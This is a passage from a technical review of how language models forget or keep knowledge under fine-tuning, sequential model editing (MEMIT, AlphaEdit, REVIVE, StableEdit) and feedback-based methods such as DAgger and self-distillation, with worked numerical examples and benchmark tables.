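where $\bar{H}_B$ is a weighted average of the loss's curvature along the straight line between the old and new weights. A model that has just finished learning mathematics is close to a point where the mathematics loss is flat. Its gradient there is nearly zero, so the first term predicts almost no change in any direction, but the loss may still rise steeply a little further away.

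The second term is easy to overlook because it is tiny for a single step. In the two-weight model, suppose the gradient for B is zero and its curvature is 1 in every direction. One step on A moves the weights by about 0.022 and raises the loss on B by 0.00025. A hundred steps in the same direction move the weights a hundred times as far and raise the loss by 2.5, ten thousand times as much. Small updates can therefore do serious damage if they add up, and a long series of direct edits can make a model collapse.

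Ding and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation. They picked out the parts of the question-answering update that seemed most likely to affect mathematics. Just after the mathematics stage, the mathematics loss curved 4.5 to 7.4 times as sharply in the direction of those parts as in comparable random directions. But by the end of the question-answering stage the measured curvature was negative, and they did not measure the average curvature along the whole path. Curvature is a plausible cause of the damage, but they haven't shown how much of the damage it explains.

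Another limit is that contributions from different weights can cancel. With $g_A = (2, 1)$ and $g_B = (1, -2)$, the two weights contribute $+2$ and $-2$, so the dot product is zero and plain gradient descent on A would leave the loss on B almost unchanged. But most training uses optimisers such as Adam, which scale the step separately for each weight. If the optimiser doubles the step on the second weight, the contributions become $+2$ and $-4$, and the loss on B rises by 0.02. Such cancellation is common. In the robot model, about a third of the contributions from different parts of the network cancelled out when two tasks were compared.

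The damage in Ding and colleagues' model occurred even though the 10% of neurons that changed most in mathematics training overlapped little with the 10% that changed most in question-answering training. The neurons most active in the two subjects overlapped far more, with about half of the combined set active in both. Question-answering training can therefore damage mathematics by changing neurons that mathematics uses, even if mathematics training barely changed them.

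Reversing the question-answering update in a selected 9.8 per cent of the network recovered 57 per cent of the lost mathematics score and lowered the question-answering score by only 0.13 points. Reversing it in a carefully selected 1.3 per cent recovered 20 per cent of the loss, whereas reversing it in a random 1.3 per cent made mathematics slightly worse. Each of these models comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

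### Replay

With replay, each training step combines the gradients of old and new cases. In the original two-weight example, adding the American record's gradient in full gives $(2,1) + (1,-3) = (3,-2)$. A step against this sum improves both A and B but raises the loss on C, the unseen British record, by 0.01. Adding only a fifth of the American gradient gives $(2.2, 0.4)$, and a step against that improves all three. Too much replay can therefore keep a correction from improving unseen cases.

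The hospital's file of past corrections contains no American records, so it would have to collect some to replay. It would also have to decide how many old records to keep. Riemer and colleagues use reservoir sampling, which gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the store. If the store holds 100 examples and the model has seen 10,000, each has a 1 per cent chance of being in the store, so rare cases may be missing from it.

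Riemer and colleagues also tried to make future updates conflict less. Their method, meta-experience replay, trains on stored and new examples in a way that approximately minimises

$$L_i + L_j - \alpha\,(g_i \cdot g_j)$$

for pairs of examples $i$ and $j$. The last term rewards weights at which the two gradients agree. Calculating its effect exactly would require expensive second derivatives, so the method makes a series of small trial steps and moves the weights part of the way towards the result. It beat earlier methods on several benchmarks, but those used small networks and simple image or game tasks, and the method has to process each new example several times.

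Replay can also repair damage after it occurs. A short period of mathematics training raised the mathematics score of Ding and colleagues' final model from 57.7 to 66.0, almost its earlier peak, while the other three scores changed by less than a point. Replaying all four subjects raised the mathematics score to only 63.5. The targeted repair takes less compute, but someone has to notice which ability has declined.

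### Penalties on important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) lets the model change any weight but adds a penalty for moving those that mattered to earlier tasks. It trains on

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2,$$

where $\theta_i^{*}$ is the old value of weight $i$, $F_i$ estimates how sensitive the model's old predictions are to that weight, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In effect, $F_i$ is a rough measure of curvature, so EWC can discourage damage that the first-order rule misses. It doesn't need to keep the old examples once it has calculated $F_i$.

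EWC's penalty applies whether a change would harm the old tasks or help them. If it is strong enough to protect old abilities, it can also prevent the model from learning new ones. This happened in Grassi's test, where EWC retained the old customer intents but learned the new ones poorly. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's digit tasks, EWC failed both to retain the old tasks and to learn the new ones. It was also slow, taking 169 seconds to train on the rotated digits, compared with 11 for plain training and 135 for GEM.

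### Gradient projection

Projection removes the part of an update that would harm a protected case. To protect the American record in the two-weight example, the engineer subtracts the part of $g_A$ that points along $g_B$:

$$\tilde{g}_A = g_A - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{g_B \cdot g_B}\,g_B = (2,1) + \tfrac{1}{10}(1,-3) = (2.1,\ 0.7).$$

The dot product of this new direction with $g_B$ is zero, so to first order the update does not change the loss on the American record. The loss on the corrected record now falls by 0.049 instead of 0.050, and the loss on the unseen British record by 0.035 instead of 0.040. Most of the improvement on the unseen record remains because only a small part of the original update conflicted with the American record.

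GEM projects an update only when it would harm a stored task, so updates can still improve stored tasks. A newer method, OGPSA, removes the whole component along the protected gradients, including any part that would have helped. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, used OGPSA while training language models to refuse harmful requests. This training often makes models worse at other things. To represent general ability, they used gradients from small sets of helpful and truthful answers, which they recalculated regularly. OGPSA does not address the reverse problem, in which later training undoes safety training.

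The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on 10,000 safety examples from an existing dataset. Higher scores are better.

| Training method | Refusing harmful requests | Short factual questions | Following instructions | Handling deliberately altered text | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 3.3 | 64.3 | 77.6 | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 90.5 | 0.8 | 57.3 | 69.5 | 1 h 49 min |
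| With replay of 10,000 general examples | 70.4 | 3.5 | 53.4 | 75.4 | 4 h 5 min |
| With a LoRA adapter | 95.5 | 0.7 | 51.4 | 69.8 | Not reported |
| With OGPSA | 87.4 | 3.6 | 63.0 | 69.7 | 2 h 56 min |

OGPSA preserved factual accuracy and most of the model's ability to follow instructions, but lost about three points on refusals. It barely helped with altered text, which neither reference set represented. In a related test with a different training method, protecting only helpfulness left the factual score at 1.9, while protecting only truthfulness raised it to 3.2. Engineers therefore have to anticipate which abilities need protection.

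The protected gradients also go out of date as the weights change. When Sun and colleagues calculated them only once, the factual score was 1.5, no better than without projection. Projection relies on the first-order rule, so it can't prevent damage from curvature.

### Adapters

The hospital can remove a LoRA adapter at any time and recover the old model, but while the adapter is active, it changes the computation for every input, including American dates. In the table above, the model with an adapter followed instructions less well than the one with plain fine-tuning. The model with an adapter also lost most of the old intents in Grassi's test.

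Giving every hospital its own adapter would avoid conflicts between hospitals. But the system would then have to choose the right adapter for each record, and a lesson learned at one hospital would not reach the others. An adapter's small size also limits how much it can learn.

### Sparse updates

A sparse update changes only a few weights, ideally ones that other inputs rarely use. In the Meta study *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) designed a model for such updates by replacing one of its layers with a trainable table of a million slots. For each token, each of the layer's four lookup heads finds the 32 slots that match best and combines their contents. The slots are model weights, unlike the text in an external memory.

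Training only the slots that an example uses isn't sparse enough, because some of them also serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore scored each slot $i$ by

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{N+1}{n_i+1},$$

where $c(i)$ counts how often the current batch of examples used the slot, and $n_i$ is the number of $N$ batches of ordinary text that used it. Suppose one slot accounts for 5 per cent of the current uses and appears in 900 of 1,000 ordinary batches, while another accounts for 1 per cent and appears in only 4. The second scores about ten times as high. Training then changes only the highest-scoring slots, 500 of them in the main test.

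The researchers taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 facts from TriviaQA one after another and measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions, another set of factual questions. The score on NaturalQuestions fell by 89 per cent with full fine-tuning, 71 per cent with LoRA and 11 per cent with sparse updates. The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts as the other two. Part of its advantage came from a simpler optimiser that did not help the others, but the sparse method also forgot less when all three used the same optimiser.

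This is strong evidence that sparse updates reduce forgetting, but not evidence of carry-over, because the test used the same facts the model had just learned. A rule such as "in British records, the day comes first" has to affect many inputs, and the slots that affect many inputs may be the widely used ones that the score excludes.

The method also needs a model with such a table. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added tables to an existing half-billion-weight model by replacing three of its layers. This initially made the model worse, so they had to retrain the new parts on thousands of general conversations before teaching it new facts. Sparse updates then caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but full fine-tuning had learned little in the same number of steps. The best way of scoring the slots depended on the facts the model was learning.

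### When a model stops being able to learn

A model may also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things, even if it remembers the old ones well. This failure calls for a separate test, since backward transfer measures only what happens to earlier tasks. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) compares the accuracy on each new task with that of an independent model trained on that task alone:

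$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\left(R_{i,i} - R_i^{\text{ind}}\right).$$

A positive score means earlier learning helped with new tasks, and a negative score means it hindered them. On a series of image tasks, EWC, which stabilises the network's weights, scored 0.2 points. A method that instead stabilises the network's outputs on selected past examples scored 6.1. EWC's penalty may have prevented the network from using what it had learned well, though the network did no worse than one trained from scratch.

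Ordinary training can cause a loss of plasticity even without any penalty. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Nature, 2024), Dohare and colleagues trained networks on thousands of tasks in sequence, each of which involved telling two kinds of image apart. In one setting, accuracy on a new task fell from 89 per cent on early tasks to 77 per cent by the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model. Many units had stopped responding to any input, and the weights had grown large. They prevented the decline with continual backprop, an algorithm that resets a few little-used units at a time.

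Later work has looked for better ways to reset a network. *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2025) found that resetting individual weights works better than resetting whole units in small networks and in networks with layer normalisation, a common component of language models. These experiments still used networks much smaller than today's language models.

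Ding and colleagues' results allow a rough check on whether a language model loses its ability to learn new subjects, because they also trained a separate copy of the original model on each subject. The model trained in sequence scored 0.4 points lower than the separate copy in mathematics, 1.0 lower in question answering and 0.3 higher in writing. It had forgotten a good deal of mathematics but still learned new subjects almost as well as a fresh copy. Four stages are too few to rule out a decline like the one Dohare and colleagues found. A hospital that retrains its model every month could watch for such a decline by occasionally training a fresh copy on the latest corrections and comparing the two models on unseen records of the same class.

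## Editing the weights one correction at a time

Fine-tuning reaches a new answer through many small steps, while model editing tries to calculate the necessary weight change directly from a single correction. Model editing is designed for facts, such as the name of a hospital's new director, because a fact has a clear subject and a short answer. In the experiments below, which involve no experts, the corrections come from benchmark datasets, and some of the corrections are deliberately false.

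### A layer as a table of keys and values

Most of these methods follow a recipe called locate-then-edit, which *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Many layers of a language model contain a pair of weight matrices that work like a lookup table. One matrix turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the key. The other, $W_0$, turns the key into a second list called the value, which influences the answer.

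Researchers first locate the layers that matter most for recalling facts. To change the answer to "The president of the United States is", the method takes the key $k$ at the last token of the subject, "States", and searches for a value $v$ that makes the model produce the new name. It then looks for a weight change $\Delta$ that gives this value for this key and alters other values as little as possible. For several facts at once, it minimises

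$$\lVert (W_0+\Delta)K - V \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta K_0 \rVert^2.$$

The columns of $K$ are the new keys, the columns of $V$ are the values they should produce, and the columns of $K_0$ are the keys of knowledge to preserve. The solution is

$$\Delta = R K^{\top}(C_0 + K K^{\top})^{-1},$$

where $R = V - W_0K$ holds the gaps between the desired and current values, and $C_0 = K_0K_0^{\top}$ summarises the keys to preserve.

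Suppose a layer has only two weights and its value is a single number. It stores fact A at key $(2, 0)$ and fact B at key $(0, 1)$, and a correction at key $(2, 3)$ requires the value there to rise by 11. Then

$$\Delta = 11\,\begin{pmatrix}2 & 3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}8 & 6\\ 6 & 10\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The corrected value rises by $2 \times 0.5 + 3 \times 3 = 10$, nearly the full 11, while A's value shifts by 1 and B's by 3. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so they have much more room to keep facts apart.

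The formula also shows that locate-then-edit works against carry-over to other subjects by design. A paraphrase usually names the same subject and produces a similar key, so it gets nearly the same new value. An unseen British record produces a different key. If that key resembles those in $K_0$, the formula counts any change to its value as an error, even one that would fix the date.

### What the usual tests measure

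Researchers normally judge edits by a standard set of tests, only some of which correspond to the four test sets that distinguish a patch from lasting improvement.

| Test | Question to the edited model | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success | The corrected question, word for word | Repair rate |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words | Repair of close copies |
| Persona | The same question in the style of, say, a pirate | Repair of more distant copies |
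| Unrelated facts | Questions about other subjects | Damage outside the class |
| Retention | The earliest corrected questions, after many later edits | Hold rate |
| Further reasoning | A question that combines two corrected facts | Use of the facts in a new task |

None of these tests measures whether a correction carries over to unseen cases of the same class. Papers often call the paraphrase score "generalisation", but it covers only rewordings of a single fact. The test of further reasoning comes closest, although the model has already received both facts.

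Scores also depend on how strictly researchers define a correct answer. On the dataset CounterFact, the usual method counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model would say something else. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HiEdit*, report 66.5 per cent success for their editor under this scoring, but 31.7 per cent when the new answer had to be the model's top choice.

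### Why models collapse

After enough edits, many models forget the corrections and also lose much of their general ability. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, looked for the cause in the structure of the weights. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

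Each part measures how far the input points in the direction $v_i$, multiplies the result by a strength $\sigma_i$, and outputs it in the direction $u_i$. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt layers of Llama 3 8B from only the strongest parts, which made up 5 per cent of the total strength, and the model kept about 63 per cent of its performance on general language tests. They also found that random changes to the strongest parts did severe damage, while changes of equal size to the weakest parts did very little.

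They then applied 2,000 edits with MEMIT, a standard locate-then-edit method, in 20 rounds of 100. Performance held up at first, fell quickly after round 10 and had almost vanished by round 20. Meanwhile, the strongest directions rotated until they were nearly at right angles to their original positions.

The timing leaves some doubt about the cause. The overall measure of change in the strongest parts dropped sharply only after about round 15, when the model was already failing. Better evidence comes from an intervention. Zhang and colleagues built a filter called REVIVE that splits each update into

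$$\Delta W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}$$

and deletes every term in which $u_i$ or $v_j$ belongs to the strongest parts of the original matrix. The edit has to use the weaker directions that remain.

The table shows Llama 3 8B after 10,000 edits, made in rounds of 100. NSE is another editing method. ZsRE is a set of factual questions scored more strictly than CounterFact.

| Method | ZsRE, edit success | CounterFact, edit success | CounterFact, neighbouring facts |
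|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 35.7% | 7.0% | 89.7% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 62.3% | 48.1% |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 83.5% | 95.6% | 62.2% |
| NSE | 45.6% | 77.6% | 86.1% |
| NSE with REVIVE | 94.4% | 98.9% | 65.7% |

MEMIT's 62.3 per cent on CounterFact should be read against the 50 per cent that a ruined model would score by ranking the two answers at random. The collapse is much clearer in MEMIT's ZsRE score. In a separate test on the older model GPT-J, the norm of one edited matrix, a measure of its size, grew from 106 to 20,947 over 10,000 MEMIT edits, but only to 163 with REVIVE.

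The filter prevented collapse, which supports the spectral explanation, but the edits still affected neighbouring facts. Accuracy on those facts fell from 89.7 to 62.2 per cent with MEMIT and REVIVE. Zhang and colleagues point out that a method can score well on neighbouring facts by failing to edit the model. This may explain NSE's high score without the filter, but the neighbouring facts that models got wrong after editing with REVIVE are still regressions. Models with REVIVE also retained only about 86 per cent of their general performance on average.

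### Making a sequence equal to one batch

Editing all the facts at once usually works much better than editing them one after another. In a test by Liu and colleagues, MEMIT and a newer method, AlphaEdit, failed after about 2,000 edits made one at a time to Llama 3 8B, but a single batch of 10,000 edits still worked.

The two-weight example shows why. Suppose a second correction, at key $(2, -3)$, also requires a rise of 11. The first edit lowered the value there by 8, so the gap is now 19. An editor that fits only the new correction and facts A and B raises the second value to 9.3 above its original level, but lowers the first corrected value from 10 above its original level to 3.8 below it. Solving for both corrections together raises each value to 7.3 above its original level. Fact A also shifts by 7.3, since two weights can't fit all four facts exactly, but the total squared error is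 81 instead of 235.

Liu and colleagues found a way to get the batch answer from a sequence. With equal weight on new and old facts, their update simplifies to

$$W_{j+1} = W_j + (v_{j+1} - W_jk_{j+1})\,k_{j+1}^{\top}A_{j+1}^{-1}, \qquad A_{j+1} = A_j + k_{j+1}k_{j+1}^{\top},$$

starting from $A_0 = C_0$. The bracket contains the gap that remains after all the earlier edits, and $A$ keeps a running summary of every key so far. In the example, the second step changes $\Delta$ from $(0.5, 3)$ to $(3.67, 0)$, exactly the batch solution. The editor never has to store the full list of earlier corrections.

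They also derived limits on how large the weights can grow. An editor that ignores earlier edits can add up to a fixed amount each time, so its limit grows in proportion to the number of edits $t$. If an editor protects the earlier keys but doesn't reproduce the batch solution, its largest possible step shrinks roughly as $1/t$, so its limit grows as $\log t$. The new algorithm's limit doesn't grow with $t$ if the keys and the gaps measured from the original model stay within fixed bounds.

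Liu and colleagues tested the MEMIT version of the algorithm on Qwen3-8B, applying one edit at a time:

| Score | ZsRE, 1,000 edits | ZsRE, 10,000 edits | CounterFact, 1,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 94.8% | 90.9% | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| Paraphrase | 89.1% | 84.5% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Unrelated facts | 38.2% | 37.2% | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5% | 70.5% | 72.5% | 70.5% |

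The edits survived well, but on CounterFact only about half of them worked when the question was reworded. Scores on unrelated facts were low, though much of the shortfall may have existed before any editing. Under Wang and colleagues' strict scoring, even an unedited Llama 3 8B got only 21.7 per cent on the corresponding CounterFact test.

The equivalence is exact only for a single layer, or for several layers with independent objectives, and rounding errors can build up over a long sequence. The equivalence also requires the editor to calculate every key and target from the original model. The target for edit 10,000 therefore doesn't depend on the 9,999 earlier corrections, and in exact arithmetic the order of the corrections makes no difference. This makes the algorithm very good at preserving patches, but the editor can't learn from earlier corrections how to make later ones.

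### Choosing which layers to edit

In HiEdit, Wang and colleagues trained a small network to convert the gradient of each correction into a weight update, instead of calculating the update with a closed formula. A second network chooses which layers to change and is rewarded based on how editing only those layers compares with editing all the available ones. HiEdit changes about half of the available layers for each correction.

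After 8,000 single edits to Llama 3 8B on ZsRE, HiEdit had 82.1 per cent edit success and 80.0 per cent on paraphrases. On the earliest corrections, the average of the two scores was 75.2 per cent, about 6 points below the average for all edits. The next best method, RLEdit, had 81.4 per cent edit success but scored 70.7 per cent on the earliest corrections.

Wang and colleagues also extended the sequence to 20,000 edits. On most tasks, the general language scores of rival methods dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. HiEdit's scores were still close to the original model's on most tasks after 10,000 edits and remained strong after 20,000.

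AlphaEdit did much worse on ZsRE when edits were applied one at a time. Its edit success was 16.2 per cent in Wang and colleagues' test with 8,000 single edits, but 90.6 per cent in Zhang and colleagues' test with 10,000 edits in groups of 100. The two tests differ in other ways, but a hospital that applies each correction as it arrives shouldn't rely on results from grouped edits.

HiEdit may also choose similar layers for related facts. In a small sample of 32 questions, it tended to pick layers 20 and 24 for facts about music, and layers 14 and 15 for facts about disease. Choosing layers at random gave nearly the same edit success, between 80 and 81 per cent, but the score on unrelated facts was only 30 to 34 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for HiEdit. Good layer choices therefore seem to limit damage to unrelated facts more than they help the model learn.

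### When early edits help later ones

One finding suggests that earlier edits might help later ones succeed. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied a long series of edits to Llama 3 8B and measured success on the second half. They then applied only the second half to an unedited copy of the model. The later edits worked better when the earlier ones had come first.

This occurred with editors that use what Ma and colleagues call lifelong normalisation. Before calculating an update, the editor takes the gradient $g$ for each correction, which shows how the layer's output should change. It subtracts the average $m$ of all the gradients so far and divides by their typical spread $s$, entry by entry:

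$$\tilde g = \frac{g - m}{s}.$$

Early edits could help later ones because the model has learned something about the subject, or because the editor has better estimates of $m$ and $s$. If the samples are independent, the typical error in an average falls from a tenth of the spread after 100 corrections to a hundredth after 10,000. Better estimates would improve the scaling of later updates even if the model had learned nothing useful from the earlier facts.

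Ma and colleagues' own editor, StableEdit, begins with a warm-up, normally 2,000 edits from the same dataset as the main series. By changing the warm-up, they could test the two explanations:

| Warm-up before the main edits | Changes the weights? | Average size of the difference from the normal warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately false medical facts | Yes | 0.43 points |
| Questions from another general dataset | Yes | 0.26 points |
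| 100 examples used only to calculate $m$ and $s$ | No | 0.52 points |

When false medical facts were used as preparation for general questions, some scores rose and others fell, and the net change across all 18 was only −0.06 points. Scores should have fallen much more if learning the subject mattered. The warm-up that changed no weights lowered scores by 0.38 points on average, possibly because it used 100 examples instead of 2,000. Both results support the view that early edits mainly make the procedure more stable.

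The tests are not decisive, because the warm-up makes little difference. In one experiment, removing it lowered edit success only from 78.9 to 77.0 per cent. Ma and colleagues also did not vary the subject of the early edits in the original experiment, where those edits were the first half of the series. A direct test would fill the first half with facts on an unrelated subject and check whether the second half still benefited. A better test of cumulative learning would ask the model about the second-half facts before editing them.

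The method also makes cumulative learning of a subject less likely. Subtracting the average removes the direction that all the corrections share, which could be the lesson itself if the corrections have one in common. Ma and colleagues expect that as the editor's estimates improve, each update will depend more on what is specific to that correction, and updates for unrelated edits will become almost perpendicular. They found that successive updates had a cosine similarity close to zero. Such updates rarely interfere with each other, but they can do little to reinforce each other.

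Ma and colleagues describe the effect of removing normalisation as a collapse, but in one of their tests the model edited without it scored almost exactly the same as the unedited model, with 39.1 per cent edit success for both, because the updates had become too small to have much effect. A larger step size might have made the comparison fairer, so the experiment doesn't show that normalisation is the only way to keep edits stable.

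### An unexpected gain on unrelated questions

Scores on unrelated questions provide some evidence that corrections carry over. An editing method is supposed to leave these answers unchanged, so the score should at best stay the same. But StableEdit raised Mistral 7B's score substantially on three of the four datasets.

| Dataset | Edits | Unrelated questions, unedited model | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
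| ZsRE | 20,000 | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| FEVER, true-or-false claims | 20,000 | 2.0% | 83.9% |
| UltraEditBench | 20,000 | 31.1% | 68.4% |
| WikiBigEdit | about 17,000 | 41.6% | 47.4% |
| WikiBigEdit | 500,000 | 41.6% | 56.5% |

The improvement on FEVER probably comes mostly from learning the expected answer format. Random guessing between true and false would score about 50 per cent if the labels were balanced, so a model that scores 2 per cent is probably not answering in that format. Thousands of edits that all require the same format could teach the model to use it.

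The other datasets mostly require short factual answers, so the same explanation may apply there. Some of the half a million edits, which all came from one database, may also overlap with the supposedly unrelated questions. A useful control would show the unedited model a few correctly formatted answers before the test. If the edited model still did better, that would be better evidence that it had learned about the subject. Learning a form of answer can still be worthwhile, as when FD-SCoPE learned which labels to use, but an expert who corrects facts usually hopes the model will learn more than the form.

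### How broadly a single edit applies

The clearest evidence on breadth comes from WikiBigEdit, where Ma and colleagues asked about corrected facts in increasingly different ways. The two-step questions link two facts without naming what connects them. If one edit gives the director of a hospital and another gives that director's birthplace, the two-step question is "Where was the hospital's director born?" The scores are for Mistral 7B after about 17,000 edits with StableEdit.

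| Question | Unedited | Edited | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 39.1% | 78.9% | 39.8 points |
| Paraphrase | 38.2% | 72.6% | 34.4 points |
| Persona | 35.5% | 64.0% | 28.4 points |
| Two-step reasoning | 29.9% | 37.2% | 7.3 points |

The model lost only part of the gain when questions were reworded, but most of it when they required combining facts. If the model recalled each fact independently 79 per cent of the time, it would recall both for about 62 per cent of the two-step questions. It scored 37 per cent, so failure to recall the facts is unlikely to be the whole problem. The gain on two-step questions ranged from 7 to 16 points across four models.

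Edits made with AlphaEdit can succeed and still be narrow. On Llama 3 8B, the method reached 63.2 per cent edit success and 42.6 per cent on persona questions. On two-step questions it scored 0.01 per cent, while the unedited model scored 26.4 per cent. The collapse of general ability may have contributed to this drop, but the method also ties each fact to a key at the end of the subject's name, and a two-step question never mentions the subject of the second fact.

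The same design can make two corrections about one subject conflict. Suppose an expert corrects both the department and the medical school of a doctor, Amina Khan. In "Amina Khan works in" and "Amina Khan trained in", the model has processed the same text when it reaches the end of her name, so both edits have the same key. The formula can store only one value for that key. In the two-weight example, two corrections at $(2, 3)$ would each contribute 48 per cent of their intended change to a single mixed value, which may not produce either correct answer. Liu and colleagues cite MEMIT-Merge, a 2025 method that addresses such conflicts within a batch. A single edit can also affect the answers to other questions about Khan, because they may use the same key. Testing the model on facts about other people wouldn't detect that damage.

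The best current editors can therefore preserve thousands of factual corrections, which often still hold when a question is reworded. This makes them better than exact-match patches, but there is little evidence that the corrections add up to a better understanding of a subject. The hospital could edit the model on twenty records, which would give it twenty new answers, or edit in the date rule itself, so that the model says "the day" when asked which number comes first in a British date. To read a new record correctly, the model would then have to recognise the record as British and apply the rule, and edited models are still much worse at combining facts than at repeating them.

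## Training the weights on collected corrections

Fine-tuning trains a model on a whole collection of corrections, whereas model editing writes them into the weights one at a time. A pattern shared by twenty corrections can therefore outweigh the details peculiar to each one. How well this works depends on whether the corrections respond to the model's own mistakes and on who wrote the text it trains on. Few of the experiments below involved a human expert.

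### Collecting corrections from the model's own mistakes

Suppose the hospital wants an agent to transfer patients' notes to a new system, and an expert records herself doing the job. A model trained on the recordings gets 1 per cent of steps wrong in situations like those in the recordings. Then it opens the wrong patient's file. No recording covers this, because the expert never opened the wrong file. In the worst case, the model gets every remaining step wrong.

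If the error rate is $\varepsilon$, the chance that the model has made its first mistake by step $t$ is at most $t\varepsilon$. Over a task of $T$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2},$$

which grows with the square of the task's length. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 per cent, the worst case works out at about 0.5 wrong steps in a 10-step task and 10.9 in a 50-step task. A model that recovered at once from each mistake would average 0.1 and 0.5.

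Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell addressed this problem in 2011 with an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The model attempts the task with its current weights.
2. For each situation the model reached, the expert gives the right next step.
3. Engineers add these answers to all the earlier ones and retrain the model on the full collection.
4. The retrained model attempts the task again, and the cycle repeats.

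The collection now includes the wrong patient's file, because the model opened it. Ross and colleagues proved that the number of wrong steps can then grow in proportion to $T$, if the expert could undo a mistake at limited cost and some version of the model fits the whole collection well. Expert corrections already have part of this advantage over example answers that experts write in advance, because corrections respond to something the model did.

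In 2025, researchers at Scale AI tried a variant called on-policy expert corrections with coding agents. A small model starts to fix a bug, and partway through a stronger model takes over and finishes. The small model then trains on the successful attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, this gave a relative improvement of 14 per cent for a model with 7 billion weights and 13 per cent for one with 32 billion, compared with training on the stronger model's own complete attempts. The expert here is another language model, so it can take over thousands of half-finished jobs, which a human expert such as a hospital clerk could not do.

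### What the model trains on

The simplest way to use a correction is supervised fine-tuning. The expert supplies a right answer $y^*$ to the input $x$, and training makes each of its tokens more likely by minimising

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ gives the model's probabilities. Every token counts, including those that have nothing to do with the mistake. If an expert fixes the date in a discharge letter and also happens to write shorter sentences than the model, the model learns both.

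Experts often find it easier to say what is wrong than to rewrite the answer. In 2022, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues collected people's written comments on GPT-3's summaries. The model wrote several revisions of each summary, and the researchers trained it on the revision most similar to the comment. They reported roughly human-level summaries after about 100 comments. This method, later named imitation learning from language feedback, still trains on a complete rewritten answer. Li and colleagues warn that models tend to over-edit when they rewrite, so a revision that corrects one fact may also change the structure or style.

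Self-distillation does without a rewritten answer. It uses the same model in two roles: the student sees only the input, while the teacher also sees the correction $c$. Training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's by minimising

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when they are equal. One training step goes like this:

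1. The student receives a record dated 03/04/2026, without the correction, and writes "admitted on 4 March".
2. The teacher receives the record and the correction. It writes nothing. At each position in the student's answer, it only calculates how likely it would have been to continue with each possible token.
3. The algorithm compares the two sets of probabilities, position by position.
4. Gradient descent moves the student's weights to reduce the difference, with the teacher held fixed so that it can't drift towards the student.

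Suppose the student gives "4" a probability of 90 per cent and "3" a probability of 10 per cent, while the teacher gives them 5 and 95 per cent. The divergence at that position is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.95)$, or about 2.4. At "admitted on" the probabilities are nearly the same, so those words add almost nothing. "March" may also add little, because even the teacher would expect it after "4". Nearly all of the training signal therefore comes from the one token where the mistake happened.

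In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) asked the model Qwen3-8B for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and it wrote one that included n. Given the feedback "Don't include n," the model's probabilities changed at only a few tokens, around the mistake, though nobody had shown it a correct solution.

This is close to DAgger, with the teacher in the expert's place. The human expert writes one comment, and the teacher turns it into a judgement on every token. A comment worded as a rule could also apply to records other than the one that prompted it. The hospital could give the teacher the comment "in British records, the day comes first" along with records that nobody has corrected, including American ones, where a good teacher would leave the reading unchanged.

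The method depends on the teacher being better than the student. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) checked this for their version, SDFT, in which the teacher sees an expert demonstration of the task. A model with 7 billion weights picked the right software tool for a request 42 per cent of the time alone and 100 per cent of the time with a demonstration. The perfect score is less impressive because the demonstration was for the same request. But the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found the reasoning valid in all of them, so the teacher had probably not just copied the answer.

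The teacher's measured divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. A student that imitates the teacher therefore needs to change less.

Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results when they swapped the two distributions in the textbook formula above. The swap weights the comparison by the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's. During training, they also moved the teacher's weights slowly toward the student's.

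### Evidence that on-policy training forgets less

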